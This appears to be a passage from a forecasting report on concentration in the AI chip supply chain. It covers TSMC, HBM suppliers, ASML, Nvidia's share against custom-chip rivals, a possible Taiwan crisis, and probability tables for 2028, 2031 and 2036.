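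Logic supply will probably tighten next, as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to the 3-nanometre process. Shilov (2026) reports in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* that TSMC expects wafer shipments for AI accelerators to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 82 percent a year. If that rate continued and the supply of advanced wafers grew by an assumed 25 percent a year, the four designers' share would rise from 12 percent in 2025 to about 37 percent in 2028. They would then bid against each other much more than they do now.

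### Leading-edge logic

TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for chips at 5 nanometres and below. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* shows TSMC's share of revenue in the wider foundry market rising from 69 percent in late 2024 to 73 percent in early 2026. Samsung, in second place, had 7 percent at the end of 2025.

A new foundry needs a working process, a factory that costs around $20 billion, and customers willing to design chips for it. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach full production. A company that started in 2027 would reach full production between 2032 and 2034.

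TSMC is expanding faster than ever. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, 70 to 80 percent of it on advanced processes. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) cites an average forecast of $75 billion for 2027. TSMC plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six elsewhere. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an IDC analysis, reports that TSMC has raised its target for 3-nanometre capacity to 165,000 wafers a month.

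Samsung and Intel are the most credible challengers because both already make chips at this level. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), both had 2-nanometre-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, but these were their own products, a phone processor and a PC processor. TSMC has since overtaken them in volume. Its 2-nanometre process brought in 8 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). That is roughly $3 billion. Intel's foundry business earned $307 million from outside customers in all of 2025, mostly for packaging, according to Shilov.

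Samsung looks the stronger of the two. Its memory profits can pay for years of foundry losses, and in July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make its AI6 chip in Texas. Samsung's main task is still to raise the yield of its 2-nanometre process, according to Counterpoint Research.

Rapidus, which Japanese companies founded in 2022 with government backing, is using IBM technology and aims to start mass production of 2-nanometre chips in 2027. It has estimated that reaching mass production will cost about ¥5 trillion, or more than $30 billion. It has never made chips in volume, so even a successful start would probably leave it with only a few percent of the market in 2031.

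Another possible entrant may end up increasing TSMC's share. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip factory project called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use the project's capacity. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such plant.

Even if TSMC's share of leading-edge production fell by 15 percentage points by 2036, most AI chips would still depend on it. If TSMC held 75 percent and two rivals held 15 and 10 percent, the HHI would be 5,950. A leader can fall behind, as Intel did in the late 2010s, but rivals overtook Intel only after years of delays in its manufacturing. TSMC says its next major process, A14, is on schedule for 2028.

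### Packaging

TSMC also does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, but other companies can enter this layer more easily. Its own capacity has grown very quickly:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (expected) | 130,000–140,000 |
| 2027 (expected) | 200,000–260,000 |

The figures through 2025 are the ones Epoch AI uses. For 2026, Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) gives 130,000, and TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the bank Mizuho forecasts 140,000. The range for 2027 runs from TSMC's reported minimum target to the most optimistic supply-chain estimates. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will reach 260,000 only in 2028.

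Going from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers is a 1.86-fold increase. For total computing power to grow 2.5-fold in the same period, each packaged wafer would have to carry about 1.35 times as much computing power as a year earlier. Faster chips can provide that, but larger packages make it harder because fewer fit on a wafer.

Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Developing a logic process takes far longer. Intel offers a rival packaging method called EMIB, which connects chips through small silicon bridges instead of one large silicon layer. The newsletter AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and cloud companies are also seeking capacity from Amkor, an American packaging company, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. This is weak evidence of how much work has moved, but Zeng also describes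 packaging orders spilling over from TSMC.

Package size is a serious obstacle for these rivals. Wei said in October that TSMC was already making packages five times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that he believed no other company could. He has an interest in saying this, but the newest AI chips do need very large packages. TSMC is developing packages nine and 14 times the single-exposure area. Rivals will probably win work on smaller chips and simpler packaging steps first. Some already work as TSMC's partners, so TSMC could lose packaging share without losing control of the orders.

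### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint figures in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that Bernstein, using Korean export data, estimates Samsung took the lead in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion to SK Hynix's $7.6 billion.

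The suppliers are competing for share, but this hardly changes concentration. The second-quarter shares give an HHI of about 3,900. The bank UBS forecasts that Samsung will have 41 percent and SK Hynix 39 percent in 2027, measured by memory capacity shipped. If Micron had the rest, the HHI would be about 3,600, close to the minimum of 3,333 for three firms.

A fourth maker would need to produce the DRAM inside an HBM stack with an up-to-date process, stack and connect many thin chips, and pass tests by Nvidia or another customer. Even SK Hynix, the leader, had signal problems in its newest generation, HBM4, which delayed customer approval and pushed full production into the third quarter of 2026. Factories are also expensive. In 2024 SK Hynix put the long-term cost of M15X, a new plant in South Korea, at more than 20 trillion won, or about $15 billion.

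No obvious candidate outside China is close to becoming a fourth supplier of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Taiwan's Nanya had DRAM revenue of $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 2 percent of the world market, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). It has grown by selling older kinds of memory that the three leaders have neglected. China's CXMT is much larger and is the most likely fourth HBM supplier, but its stacks will mostly go to Chinese chips. It is safer to forecast that the market outside China will have three HBM suppliers in 2031 than to forecast how those three will rank.

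### EUV machines

ASML, still the only supplier of EUV machines, spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing the technology. It sold 44 of the machines in 2024. In 2022 it had set a target of 90 standard machines a year by 2025 or 2026, plus 20 of a more precise type, High-NA, by 2027 or 2028. A standard machine costs roughly $200 million and a High-NA machine nearly twice as much.

Memory makers now use EUV too, so TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all depend on ASML's output. In July 2026 TSMC said it foresaw no bottleneck in its expansion plans. By October it was saying that chipmaking equipment was in tight supply, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026).

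The challengers in lithography are at a much earlier stage than those in packaging. Canon sells a machine that stamps patterns onto wafers, but no one makes leading-edge processors with it in volume. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up, raised $100 million in 2025 to develop X-ray lithography. Another American start-up, xLight, is developing a new light source for EUV machines, so it would be more of a supplier to ASML than a rival.

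TSMC plans to adopt High-NA machines in 2030, so ASML's technology will probably remain central to its processes well into the 2030s. If a rival machine worked reliably in 2029 and chipmakers then needed five to seven years to build a process around it, it would first produce chips in volume between 2034 and 2036. ASML is the supplier most likely to keep its position through the last forecast date.

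### Who gets scarce capacity

While factories are full, a chip designer's sales depend on the supply it reserved earlier. Nvidia's share of HBM rose by 23 percentage points in 2025, while the market doubled. Advance orders were part of the reason, but Nvidia's newer chips also carry far more memory, and US export controls removed competing Chinese buyers. Reserved supply matters more, however, as contracts spread. Hsiao (2026) reports in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers. A new designer without such an agreement may be unable to get memory for its chip, even if the chip is good.

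A reservation protects the leading chip designer's share only until new capacity opens. Suppose Nvidia has 60 percent of 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026, or 78,000, and TSMC expands to 200,000 a year later. Nvidia's share would fall to 39 percent if it kept its 78,000 and got none of the extra capacity, and rise to 74 percent if it got all of it. How TSMC allocates new capacity can therefore change designers' shares quickly. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity but that Amazon has recently gained more 3-nanometre wafers.

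When the packaging shortage eased in 2025, Nvidia's rivals didn't catch up. Nvidia's share of packaging rose from 53 to 59 percent, and its share of new computing power stayed at about 65 percent. Memory had become the new limit, and Nvidia had secured a lot of it. This is only one episode, but it suggests that to catch up, rivals need shortages in several parts of the supply chain to ease at the same time.

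If that happened, AMD and Google could expand, and Nvidia might cut prices to use the capacity it had reserved. Nvidia's share of spending could then fall well before its share of computing power. The end of the shortage could make chip design less concentrated but memory more concentrated, because past memory gluts drove weaker companies out.

Neither change looks likely before 2028. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. TSMC is also cautious about overbuilding. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left its spending plan unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Scarcity should therefore help today's leaders much more in the 2028 forecast than in the 2031 forecast.

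### Higher prices or lost supply

Akimitsu argues that a supplier at a bottleneck threatens AI by withholding its product, because a higher price would barely change the cost of what buyers make from it. The argument rests on a standard result in economics:

percentage rise in unit cost = input's share of cost × percentage rise in its price

Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large price rise hardly matters, but a chipmaker can't make chips that need gallium without it. Akimitsu's evidence covers minerals. HBM is very different because it makes up an estimated 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, with a plausible range of 54 to 73 percent, according to Epoch AI.

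How much this matters also depends on profit margins. Manufacturing accounts for about 17 percent of the price of a B200, but about 40 percent of what Google pays for a TPU v7 if Broadcom earns a 60 percent margin. The table shows how the price of each chip would change if each input doubled in price and the designer or design partner passed on only the extra cost. It assumes both chips have the average mix of components.

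| Input that doubles in price | Rise in component cost | Rise in price of a B200 | Rise in price of a TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Packaging | 15% | 3% | 6% |
| HBM | 63% | 11% | 25% |

Akimitsu's claim holds well for logic and packaging. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes an increase that would add only about half a percent to the price of a B200. The claim is strongest for EUV machines, which account for only part of the cost of a wafer. Chinese foundries would pay much more for these machines, but export controls prevent ASML from selling to them.

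HBM is the exception, at least for competition between designers. Nvidia could absorb a doubling of memory prices and still have a large margin, while a designer with a small margin would have to raise its prices or lose money. Expensive memory therefore favours Nvidia over cheaper rivals, even if every company can buy as much as it wants.

For a large AI developer, losing access to HBM is much worse than paying more for it. Servers make up about 60 percent of the cost of a large AI data centre, so an 11 percent rise in chip prices would add at most 6 or 7 percent to the total, and the developer might build a little less. Huawei, by contrast, has customers waiting for chips that it can't make without more memory. In a shortage, higher prices and lost access overlap, because buyers without contracts are in effect cut off once suppliers sell out.

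### New plants under the same company

TSMC has committed $265 billion to Arizona. Its first factory there already makes 4-nanometre chips, and TrendForce reports that its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. The second should begin 3-nanometre production in the third quarter of 2027, and a third should make 2-nanometre chips later in the decade. TSMC is also considering Texas and plans 3-nanometre production in Japan.

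These plants change which government has jurisdiction over production, but not the number of foundry companies. Akimitsu gives Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic as 92 percent, based on a 2021 study that predates production in Arizona. If that share fell to 70 percent and the United States gained the difference, the HHI by country would fall from about 8,500 to 5,400. If TSMC owned all the new plants and kept 90 percent of the market, the HHI by firm would remain above 8,100.

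Washington would gain direct legal authority over factories that it can now influence only through TSMC or Taiwan's government. It would not gain a second supplier to turn to if TSMC had a technical failure or refused to cooperate. Samsung's factory in Texas and Intel's American factories would fill that role if they won enough customers.

The Arizona plants also depend on Taiwan for now. TSMC planned to start building its first packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026, so some wafers may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Arizona also gets the newest processes later. TSMC began 3-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2022, almost five years before the planned start in Arizona. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since TSMC expects its foreign plants to reduce its gross margin of about 66 percent by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later.

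### A crisis over Taiwan

A Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan would disrupt TSMC, the world's main foundry, which does most of its work there. Packaging would probably be the worst loss, because in mid-2026 TSMC had 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan and none operating in Arizona. Memory supply would also suffer, because SK Hynix makes its HBM in South Korea but relies on TSMC for the base layer of its HBM4 stacks.

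Sales could continue for a month or two, because chips leave the foundry about ten weeks before sale and some would already be packaged outside Taiwan or in warehouses. After that, supply would depend on Samsung, Intel and whatever TSMC could finish in Arizona.

Suppose only a tenth of non-Chinese production continued. China supplies about 3 percent of new AI computing power, so for every 97 units that other countries now produce, they would produce 9.7. If Chinese output stayed the same, China's share would rise from 3 to 24 percent. This is a rough upper figure, because a war could easily cut Chinese output too, through sanctions or damage. Still, a crisis could weaken American companies' hold on new supply even if Chinese chips did not improve.

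The usual measures of concentration would be misleading in such a year. If Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona plants each had a third of the remaining leading-edge production outside China, the HHI for foundries would drop from above 8,000 to about 3,300. The market would look less concentrated even though hardly anyone could buy new chips. Chips already in data centres would matter far more than new ones, and the companies that owned them would have most of the world's usable computing power for years.

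Recovery from a Taiwan crisis would be slow because new factories would need machines from ASML and experienced engineers, many of whom live in Taiwan. Governments would probably pay Samsung, Intel and Rapidus to expand, which could leave more foundries in the late 2030s than there would be without a crisis. A forecast should treat a Taiwan crisis as a separate case with its own probability, because averaging it into a gradual trend would describe neither outcome.

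## Combining the evidence into a ten-year forecast

To estimate whether Nvidia will keep its majority, a forecaster starts with the base rate from past chip markets, in which the leading designer had about a 5 percent chance each year of dropping below half of supply. The forecaster then adjusts that rate for each force now acting on the market, such as custom chips, better software and scarce memory. The next check is whether physical supply allows the result, since AMD can't triple its sales if TSMC can't package the chips. The forecaster assigns a probability to each layer and date only after these steps.

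### A model of relative growth

Nvidia's future share depends on how fast its rivals' output grows compared with its own. The growth of the whole market cancels out. If Nvidia supplies 60 percent of new computing power and its rivals 40 percent, then after n years:

Nvidia's share = 60 ÷ (60 + 40 × rⁿ)

Here r is the rivals' yearly growth factor divided by Nvidia's. If the rivals' output grows 2.75-fold in a year while Nvidia's grows 2.5-fold, r is 1.1. After five years at that rate, Nvidia's share is 60 ÷ (60 + 40 × 1.61), or about 48 percent. If r is 1.3 instead, its share after the same five years is about 29 percent.

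| Rivals' growth relative to Nvidia's (r) | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 62% | 66% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.05 | 58% | 54% | 48% |
| 1.1 | 55% | 48% | 37% |
| 1.2 | 51% | 38% | 20% |
| 1.3 | 47% | 29% | 10% |

Nvidia keeps its majority in 2028 if r averages less than 1.22. The limit falls to 1.08 for 2031 and 1.04 for 2036, so even a small disadvantage in growth that lasts ten years is enough to end the majority.

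The number of firms a government has to reach can stay small in all these cases. The table below assumes a plausible split of the market outside China in 2026 and the same growth rate for every rival.

| Designer | 2026 | 2031, r = 1.1 | 2031, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 60% | 48% | 29% |
| Google | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| AMD | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| Amazon | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| Fifth-largest designer | 3% | 4% | 5% |
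| All others | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| **HHI** | **about 4,150** | **about 3,250** | **about 2,600** |
| **90 percent count** | **4** | **4** | **5** |

In the last column, Nvidia loses half its share, yet five firms still account for 90 percent of supply. If ten equal rivals divided the same gains, it would take ten firms to reach 90 percent at either growth rate. The number of firms needed therefore depends much more on how sales are divided among Nvidia's rivals than on how much share Nvidia loses.

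### How fast the rivals are growing

Nvidia's share was about 65 percent in both 2024 and 2025, so r was 1.0 between those years. If its share falls to 60 percent in 2026, r will be 1.24 between 2025 and 2026. The average over the two years would then be 1.11, slightly above the highest value at which Nvidia would keep a majority in 2031.

Company forecasts for 2027 point to a similar rate. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, up 221 percent in a year. It also reports that its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the business might double in 2027. Nvidia has forecast growth of at least 70 percent. If Broadcom's AI chip revenue doubled and Nvidia's revenue grew 70 percent, Broadcom's would rise about 18 percent relative to Nvidia's (2.0 / 1.7 = 1.18). However, this compares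 revenue, and Broadcom's customers are only some of Nvidia's rivals.

A forecast of chip shipments looks much worse for Nvidia. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) projects that Nvidia will ship 9.1 million chips in 2027, up 18 percent, and Google 8 million, up 134 percent. Nvidia's share of units would fall from about 49 to 35 percent. Its rivals combined would ship about 2.1 times as many chips as in 2026, so r would be 1.76. If every company's average chip improved equally, Nvidia's share of computing power would drop from 60 to 46 percent in one year.

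However, Nvidia's average chip should improve quickly in 2027 as Rubin replaces Blackwell. Rubin is about 2.6 times as fast as the B300 in 4-bit arithmetic. If Rubin goes from a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026 to four fifths in 2027, Nvidia's average chip will become 1.7 times as fast. If the rivals' average chip became 1.3 times as fast, Nvidia would keep 53 percent of computing power. It would lose its majority if theirs became about 1.5 times as fast.

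That much improvement is possible. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Tan said that Google's new TPU 8i, which Broadcom has begun to ship, equals or surpasses Rubin. Tan helps sell the chip, so independent tests will be stronger evidence. Still, the 2027 figure could easily be above or below half.

TSMC's packaging plans don't rule out the DIGITIMES forecast. If TSMC expands from 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month to 200,000 during 2027, and packages stay the same size, Nvidia would need about 92,000 wafers a month for its extra chips, up from 78,000. Broadcom would need about 46,000, up from 20,000, if its needs grew as fast as Google's shipments. That would leave 62,000 for the other designers, nearly twice what they have now. Larger packages would mean fewer chips per wafer, however, and memory could still run short.

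The fastest-growing buyers also lean towards Nvidia's rivals. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Most of the capacity in both companies' disclosed contracts is for chips that Nvidia didn't design. Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of chips in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. But a plan this large depends on outside money. Apollo and Blackstone are helping to finance Broadcom's projects for OpenAI and Anthropic, and by September only one tranche had closed, providing $35 billion for one gigawatt.

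Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive is no longer much reason to lower the forecast for the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, reported that the board had unanimously reinstated him less than two weeks after he resigned. The board said information from the US government had satisfied it that he posed no national security risk. Customers who delayed orders in November have little reason to keep delaying them, so the forecast makes no allowance for his departure.

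### Published forecasts and their record

Few published forecasts give Nvidia's share beyond the next year or two. *Top 30+ AI Chip Makers* (Dilmegani, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence expects Nvidia to hold 70 to 75 percent of the accelerator market through 2030, but gives no date or method for the estimate. It also reports Morgan Stanley's figures for March 2026, in which Nvidia had about 85 percent of AI processor revenue, custom chips more than 10 percent and AMD less than 5 percent.

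Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts that Nvidia will keep 70 to 75 percent of the market. If that is a share of revenue, Nvidia's share of computing power would be smaller. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia chips accounted for 79 percent of spending but 64 percent of computing power. At the same relative prices, 70 to 75 percent of spending would buy 52 to 59 percent of computing power, so the forecast is compatible with Nvidia keeping only a slim majority.

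SemiAnalysis is more pessimistic about Nvidia. On 13 November 2026 it cut its forecasts of Nvidia's computing revenue by 22 percent for 2027, 39 percent for 2028, 56 percent for 2029 and 66 percent for 2030, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). It kept its forecast of Broadcom's shipment volumes and its 2027 and 2028 outlook for Amazon's Trainium chips. The main reasons for the cuts were slower revenue growth at AI developers and tighter finance for data centres without a hyperscaler behind them. Nvidia sells more to the small cloud companies that build such centres than Broadcom or Amazon does.

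SemiAnalysis cut its 2030 forecasts of total spending by 40 percent and of Nvidia's revenue by 66 percent. Nvidia's forecast share of spending therefore fell to a little more than half its earlier level (0.34 ÷ 0.60 = 0.57). If the old share was 75 percent, the new one is about 42 percent.

Much of this is a forecast of lower prices. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) gives the change in silicon area, which tracks computing power better than revenue does. The forecast for total area from 2026 to 2030 fell by 17 percent, and Nvidia accounted for 66 percent of the reduction. If Nvidia had 60 percent of the area before the revision, it would have 59 percent after it. Nvidia could lose much of its revenue lead while a government could still reach almost the same share of computing power through it.

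Forecasts of the market's size have a poor record. In early 2025, TechInsights' *Data Center AI Processor Chips and Accelerators* projected sales of $457 billion in 2030. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) raised this to more than $800 billion. The research firm IDTechEx expected just over $400 billion, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *AI Chips for Data Center and Cloud to Exceed $400 Billion* (2025). SemiAnalysis now puts spending at $392 billion in 2026, so the market may reach IDTechEx's figure more than three years early. S&P Global (2026) projects that the wider AI infrastructure market will reach $1.2 trillion in 2030.

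| Forecaster | Date of forecast | AI chip market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | Early 2025 | $457 billion |
| IDTechEx | May 2025 | Over $400 billion |
| TechInsights | January 2026 | Over $800 billion |
| SemiAnalysis | 2 November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion |
| SemiAnalysis | 13 November 2026 | $923 billion |

The definitions differ somewhat, but TechInsights' forecast rose by at least 75 percent in a year and SemiAnalysis's fell by 40 percent in 11 days. These swings are a good reason to forecast shares directly, because an error about total demand affects all the designers, and much of it cancels when one company's sales are divided by the total.

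Forecasts about individual rivals have been both too low and too high. An expert interviewed by the research firm Third Bridge in 2025 expected Google to deploy 2 to 3 million TPUs in 2026 and 3 to 4 million in 2027. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027 is at least twice the expert's. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis concluded that AMD had no chance against CUDA, but it reversed that verdict within 19 months. Intel, by contrast, set a target of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024 and abandoned it that October, according to Dilmegani.

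Optimism about Nvidia has held up reasonably well so far. Fortune (2024) quoted an analyst who called Nvidia's position an "impenetrable moat". Two years later, Nvidia's share of computing power had fallen by only about five percentage points, though Google's growth shows that Nvidia's position never protected it across the whole market. This record gives no strong reason to favour either Nvidia or its rivals, but it is a reason to use wide ranges and to be cautious about any forecast that gives a credible competitor no chance.

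### Faster design and slower factories

AI could shorten chip design much more than factory construction. If AI agents cut the time needed to develop a custom chip from two or three years to one, its designers would have to anticipate only one new generation of Nvidia products. The start-up Taalas claims it can already turn an AI model into a chip within two months by wiring the model permanently into the silicon. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas. A chip that runs only one model is a special case, and Taalas's first product runs a small one, but designers of more general chips would benefit from the same kind of automation.

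Some newcomers also avoid the parts that are hardest to buy. Taalas's design needs neither high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nor advanced packaging. Qualcomm's AI200 and Intel's Crescent Island use LPDDR, a cheaper memory found in phones. If such chips ran large models well, Nvidia's reserved supplies of HBM would protect it less from competitors.

Turning a design into a large share of the market is harder. Jon Peddie Research counts about 150 companies working on more than 200 AI chip designs. Cerebras, one of the most successful start-ups among them, expects core revenue of $880 million to $890 million in 2026, or about 0.2 percent of SemiAnalysis's estimate of world spending. A company would need sales of about $23 billion to have even 3 percent of the spending that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2028. Qualcomm aims for more than $15 billion of data-centre revenue by its 2029 fiscal year, including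 revenue from other kinds of chip. Larger companies may also buy the most promising start-ups, as AMD plans to do with Taalas.

A new leading-edge foundry needs five to seven years to reach full production. If AI cut that by a third, through faster experiments and quicker diagnosis of defects, a company that started in 2027 would get there in 2030 or 2031. It could then affect chip supply by 2036, but hardly by 2031. TSMC would have the same AI tools and more production data to use them on, and every foundry would still have to wait for machines from ASML. AI is therefore likely to increase the number of chip designers before it increases the number of foundries.

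### Four scenarios for 2036

These scenarios cover every outcome without overlapping. Their probabilities are judgements.

| Scenario | Defining condition in 2036 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One designer leads | One designer has over half of new computing power; one foundry makes over 80% of leading-edge AI logic; China supplies a fifth or less of computing power | 23% |
| Several designers, one foundry | No designer has over half; one foundry still makes over 80%; China supplies a fifth or less of computing power | 35% |
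| Factories disperse | No foundry makes over 80%; China supplies a fifth or less of computing power | 30% |
| Two large blocs | China supplies over a fifth of the world's new computing power | 12% |

Nvidia is the most likely leader in the first scenario. It would have to keep delivering a much better chip every year or two and turn its supply commitments into sales, while Google and Amazon used their own chips mainly for work that suits them. Google is a less obvious candidate, but its share reaches almost 50 percent in 2036 in the simple model with r at 1.3, which assumes that Google grows as fast as the other rivals from a much larger starting share. The HHI would then be about 2,900, down from about 4,150 in 2026, and Google would use many of its chips itself.

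Several designers sharing one foundry is the most likely outcome because it requires the fewest surprises. Nvidia might have 35 to 45 percent of supply and Google 25 to 30 percent, with Amazon, AMD, OpenAI and Meta supplying most of the rest. Cheaper chip design would encourage multiple designers, while the cost of factories would keep their orders at TSMC.

Chip production could become less concentrated if Samsung or Intel won a large part of the accelerator business. Samsung already makes the Groq 3, Nvidia's specialised inference chip, and has Tesla's order for the AI6. More orders might follow if buyers were willing to pay for a second source, or if TSMC had trouble with a new process, as Intel did. A crisis over Taiwan would spread production much faster. A reasonable guess is that each year has a 1.5 percent chance of a crisis that stops most chip production in Taiwan, which compounds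 to 14 percent over ten years. If the effects last three years, there is about a 4 percent chance that they will distort the figures for 2036.

Two blocs already exist in a limited sense, since Washington restricts Nvidia's sales to China and Beijing favours local chips. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware expect domestic designers to supply 90 percent of the Chinese market. At that share, and without exports, China would supply a fifth of the world's new computing power only if Chinese buyers took 22 percent of the total, but only about 10 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 is in China. Chinese output would have to grow 23 percent a year faster than everyone else's to go from 3 to 20 percent of the total in ten years.

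### Probabilities for 2028, 2031 and 2036

The table below adjusts the base rate for a designer's majority. The adjustments are judgements and partly overlap, so their order matters less than their rough size.

| Step | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| Custom-chip and AMD orders, and Nvidia's lower share in 2026 | −37 | −35 | −20 |
| Better software for rival chips | −2 | −5 | −5 |
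| Nvidia's reserved supply | +4 | +2 | 0 |
| AI in chip design | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| Nvidia regains a majority or another designer wins one | 0 | +3 | +5 |
| **Chance that one designer has a majority** | **55%** | **40%** | **35%** |

The first adjustment is large because Nvidia's starting share is only ten percentage points above half, and the market more than doubles every year. The adjustment for 2036 is smaller because the base rate already includes ten years of risk, and current orders help little in predicting who will be selling chips then.

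The probabilities in the next table are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections, not figures from published forecasts. They include the risk of a Taiwan crisis.

| Outcome | 2028 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One designer supplies over half of the world's new AI computing power | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| The worldwide HHI by designer is above 2,500 | 97% | 75% | 55% |
| Five or fewer designers supply 90% of new computing power outside China | 85% | 60% | 45% |
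| One foundry makes over 80% of leading-edge AI logic | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| EUV lithography has a single supplier outside China | 99% | 97% | 88% |
| China makes over a fifth of the world's new AI computing power | 2% | 4% | 12% |

In this forecast, "leading-edge AI logic" means processor dies for AI chips, measured by silicon area, made on the three newest process generations in volume production. A second lithography supplier counts once a chipmaker outside China uses its machines in volume production for layers that would otherwise need EUV.

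The HHI will probably stay high even after Nvidia loses its majority. If Nvidia had 45 percent of the market and Google had 25, their shares alone would contribute 2,650 points. By 2036 there are more ways the index could fall, for example if OpenAI, Amazon and AMD each grew to 15 percent by taking share from both Nvidia and Google.

The count of designers passes five only if all the firms below fifth place together hold more than 10 percent. Broadcom's orders don't yet suggest that this will happen. Its largest planned customer is Anthropic, which agreed in April to take 5 gigawatts from 2027, but those chips will be TPUs, which count as Google's. The clearest new designers are OpenAI and Meta. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan describes a commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips in 2027 and a plan for 3 gigawatts of Meta's by the end of 2028. Two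 more customers have placed $6 billion of orders. They could fill the fifth and sixth places by 2031, and cheaper design makes additional small designers more likely after that.

TSMC's position is safer than Nvidia's because a rival foundry needs years to build a factory and prove its process. Half or more of the risk in 2028 comes from Taiwan. By 2036 Samsung and Intel will have had time to develop several new processes, and the American government has a strong interest in one of the two companies succeeding. The 60 percent forecast for 2036 is two points above the total for the first two scenarios because TSMC could also keep its share in a world of two large blocs. ASML's position is safer still, since even a successful rival machine would arrive late in the forecast period.

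China's chances in 2028 and 2031 depend mostly on other countries losing production. The 12 percent chance for 2036 includes about two percentage points for a Taiwan crisis. The rest comes from scenarios in which China develops an EUV machine or an equally effective substitute, probably combined with slower growth elsewhere.

The three questions about designers can also be asked about the other market. Outside China, the chance of a majority is about three percentage points higher in each year, because excluding Huawei raises Nvidia's share slightly. The chance that the HHI stays above 2,500 is one or two points higher. Worldwide, the chance that five or fewer designers supply 90 percent is about five points lower, because Huawei could take one of the five places.

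### Evidence that should change the probabilities

New evidence should change the probability of an event according to how much more or less likely that evidence is if the event happens than if it doesn't. The chance that one designer has a majority in 2028 is 55 percent, or odds of 1.22 to 1. Suppose Nvidia's share for 2027 is below 52 percent, and that this result is four times as likely if the majority disappears by 2028 as if it survives. The odds then fall to 0.31 to 1 and the probability to 23 percent. A share above 58 percent would raise the probability to 83 percent if that result were four times as likely with the majority surviving as with it disappearing.

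The other changes in the table are direct judgements, in percentage points.

| Evidence | Position in late 2026 | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share of computing power in 2027 | About 60% in 2026 | Below 52%: majority in 2028 falls to 23%. Above 58%: rises to 83% |
| Broadcom's AI revenue growth in 2027 | Forecast to be about 1.2 times Nvidia's | Over 1.5 times: majority in 2031 −10. Below Nvidia's: +10 |
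| AMD's next large contract | OpenAI and Meta received rights to AMD shares | No such rights: majority in 2031 −5 |
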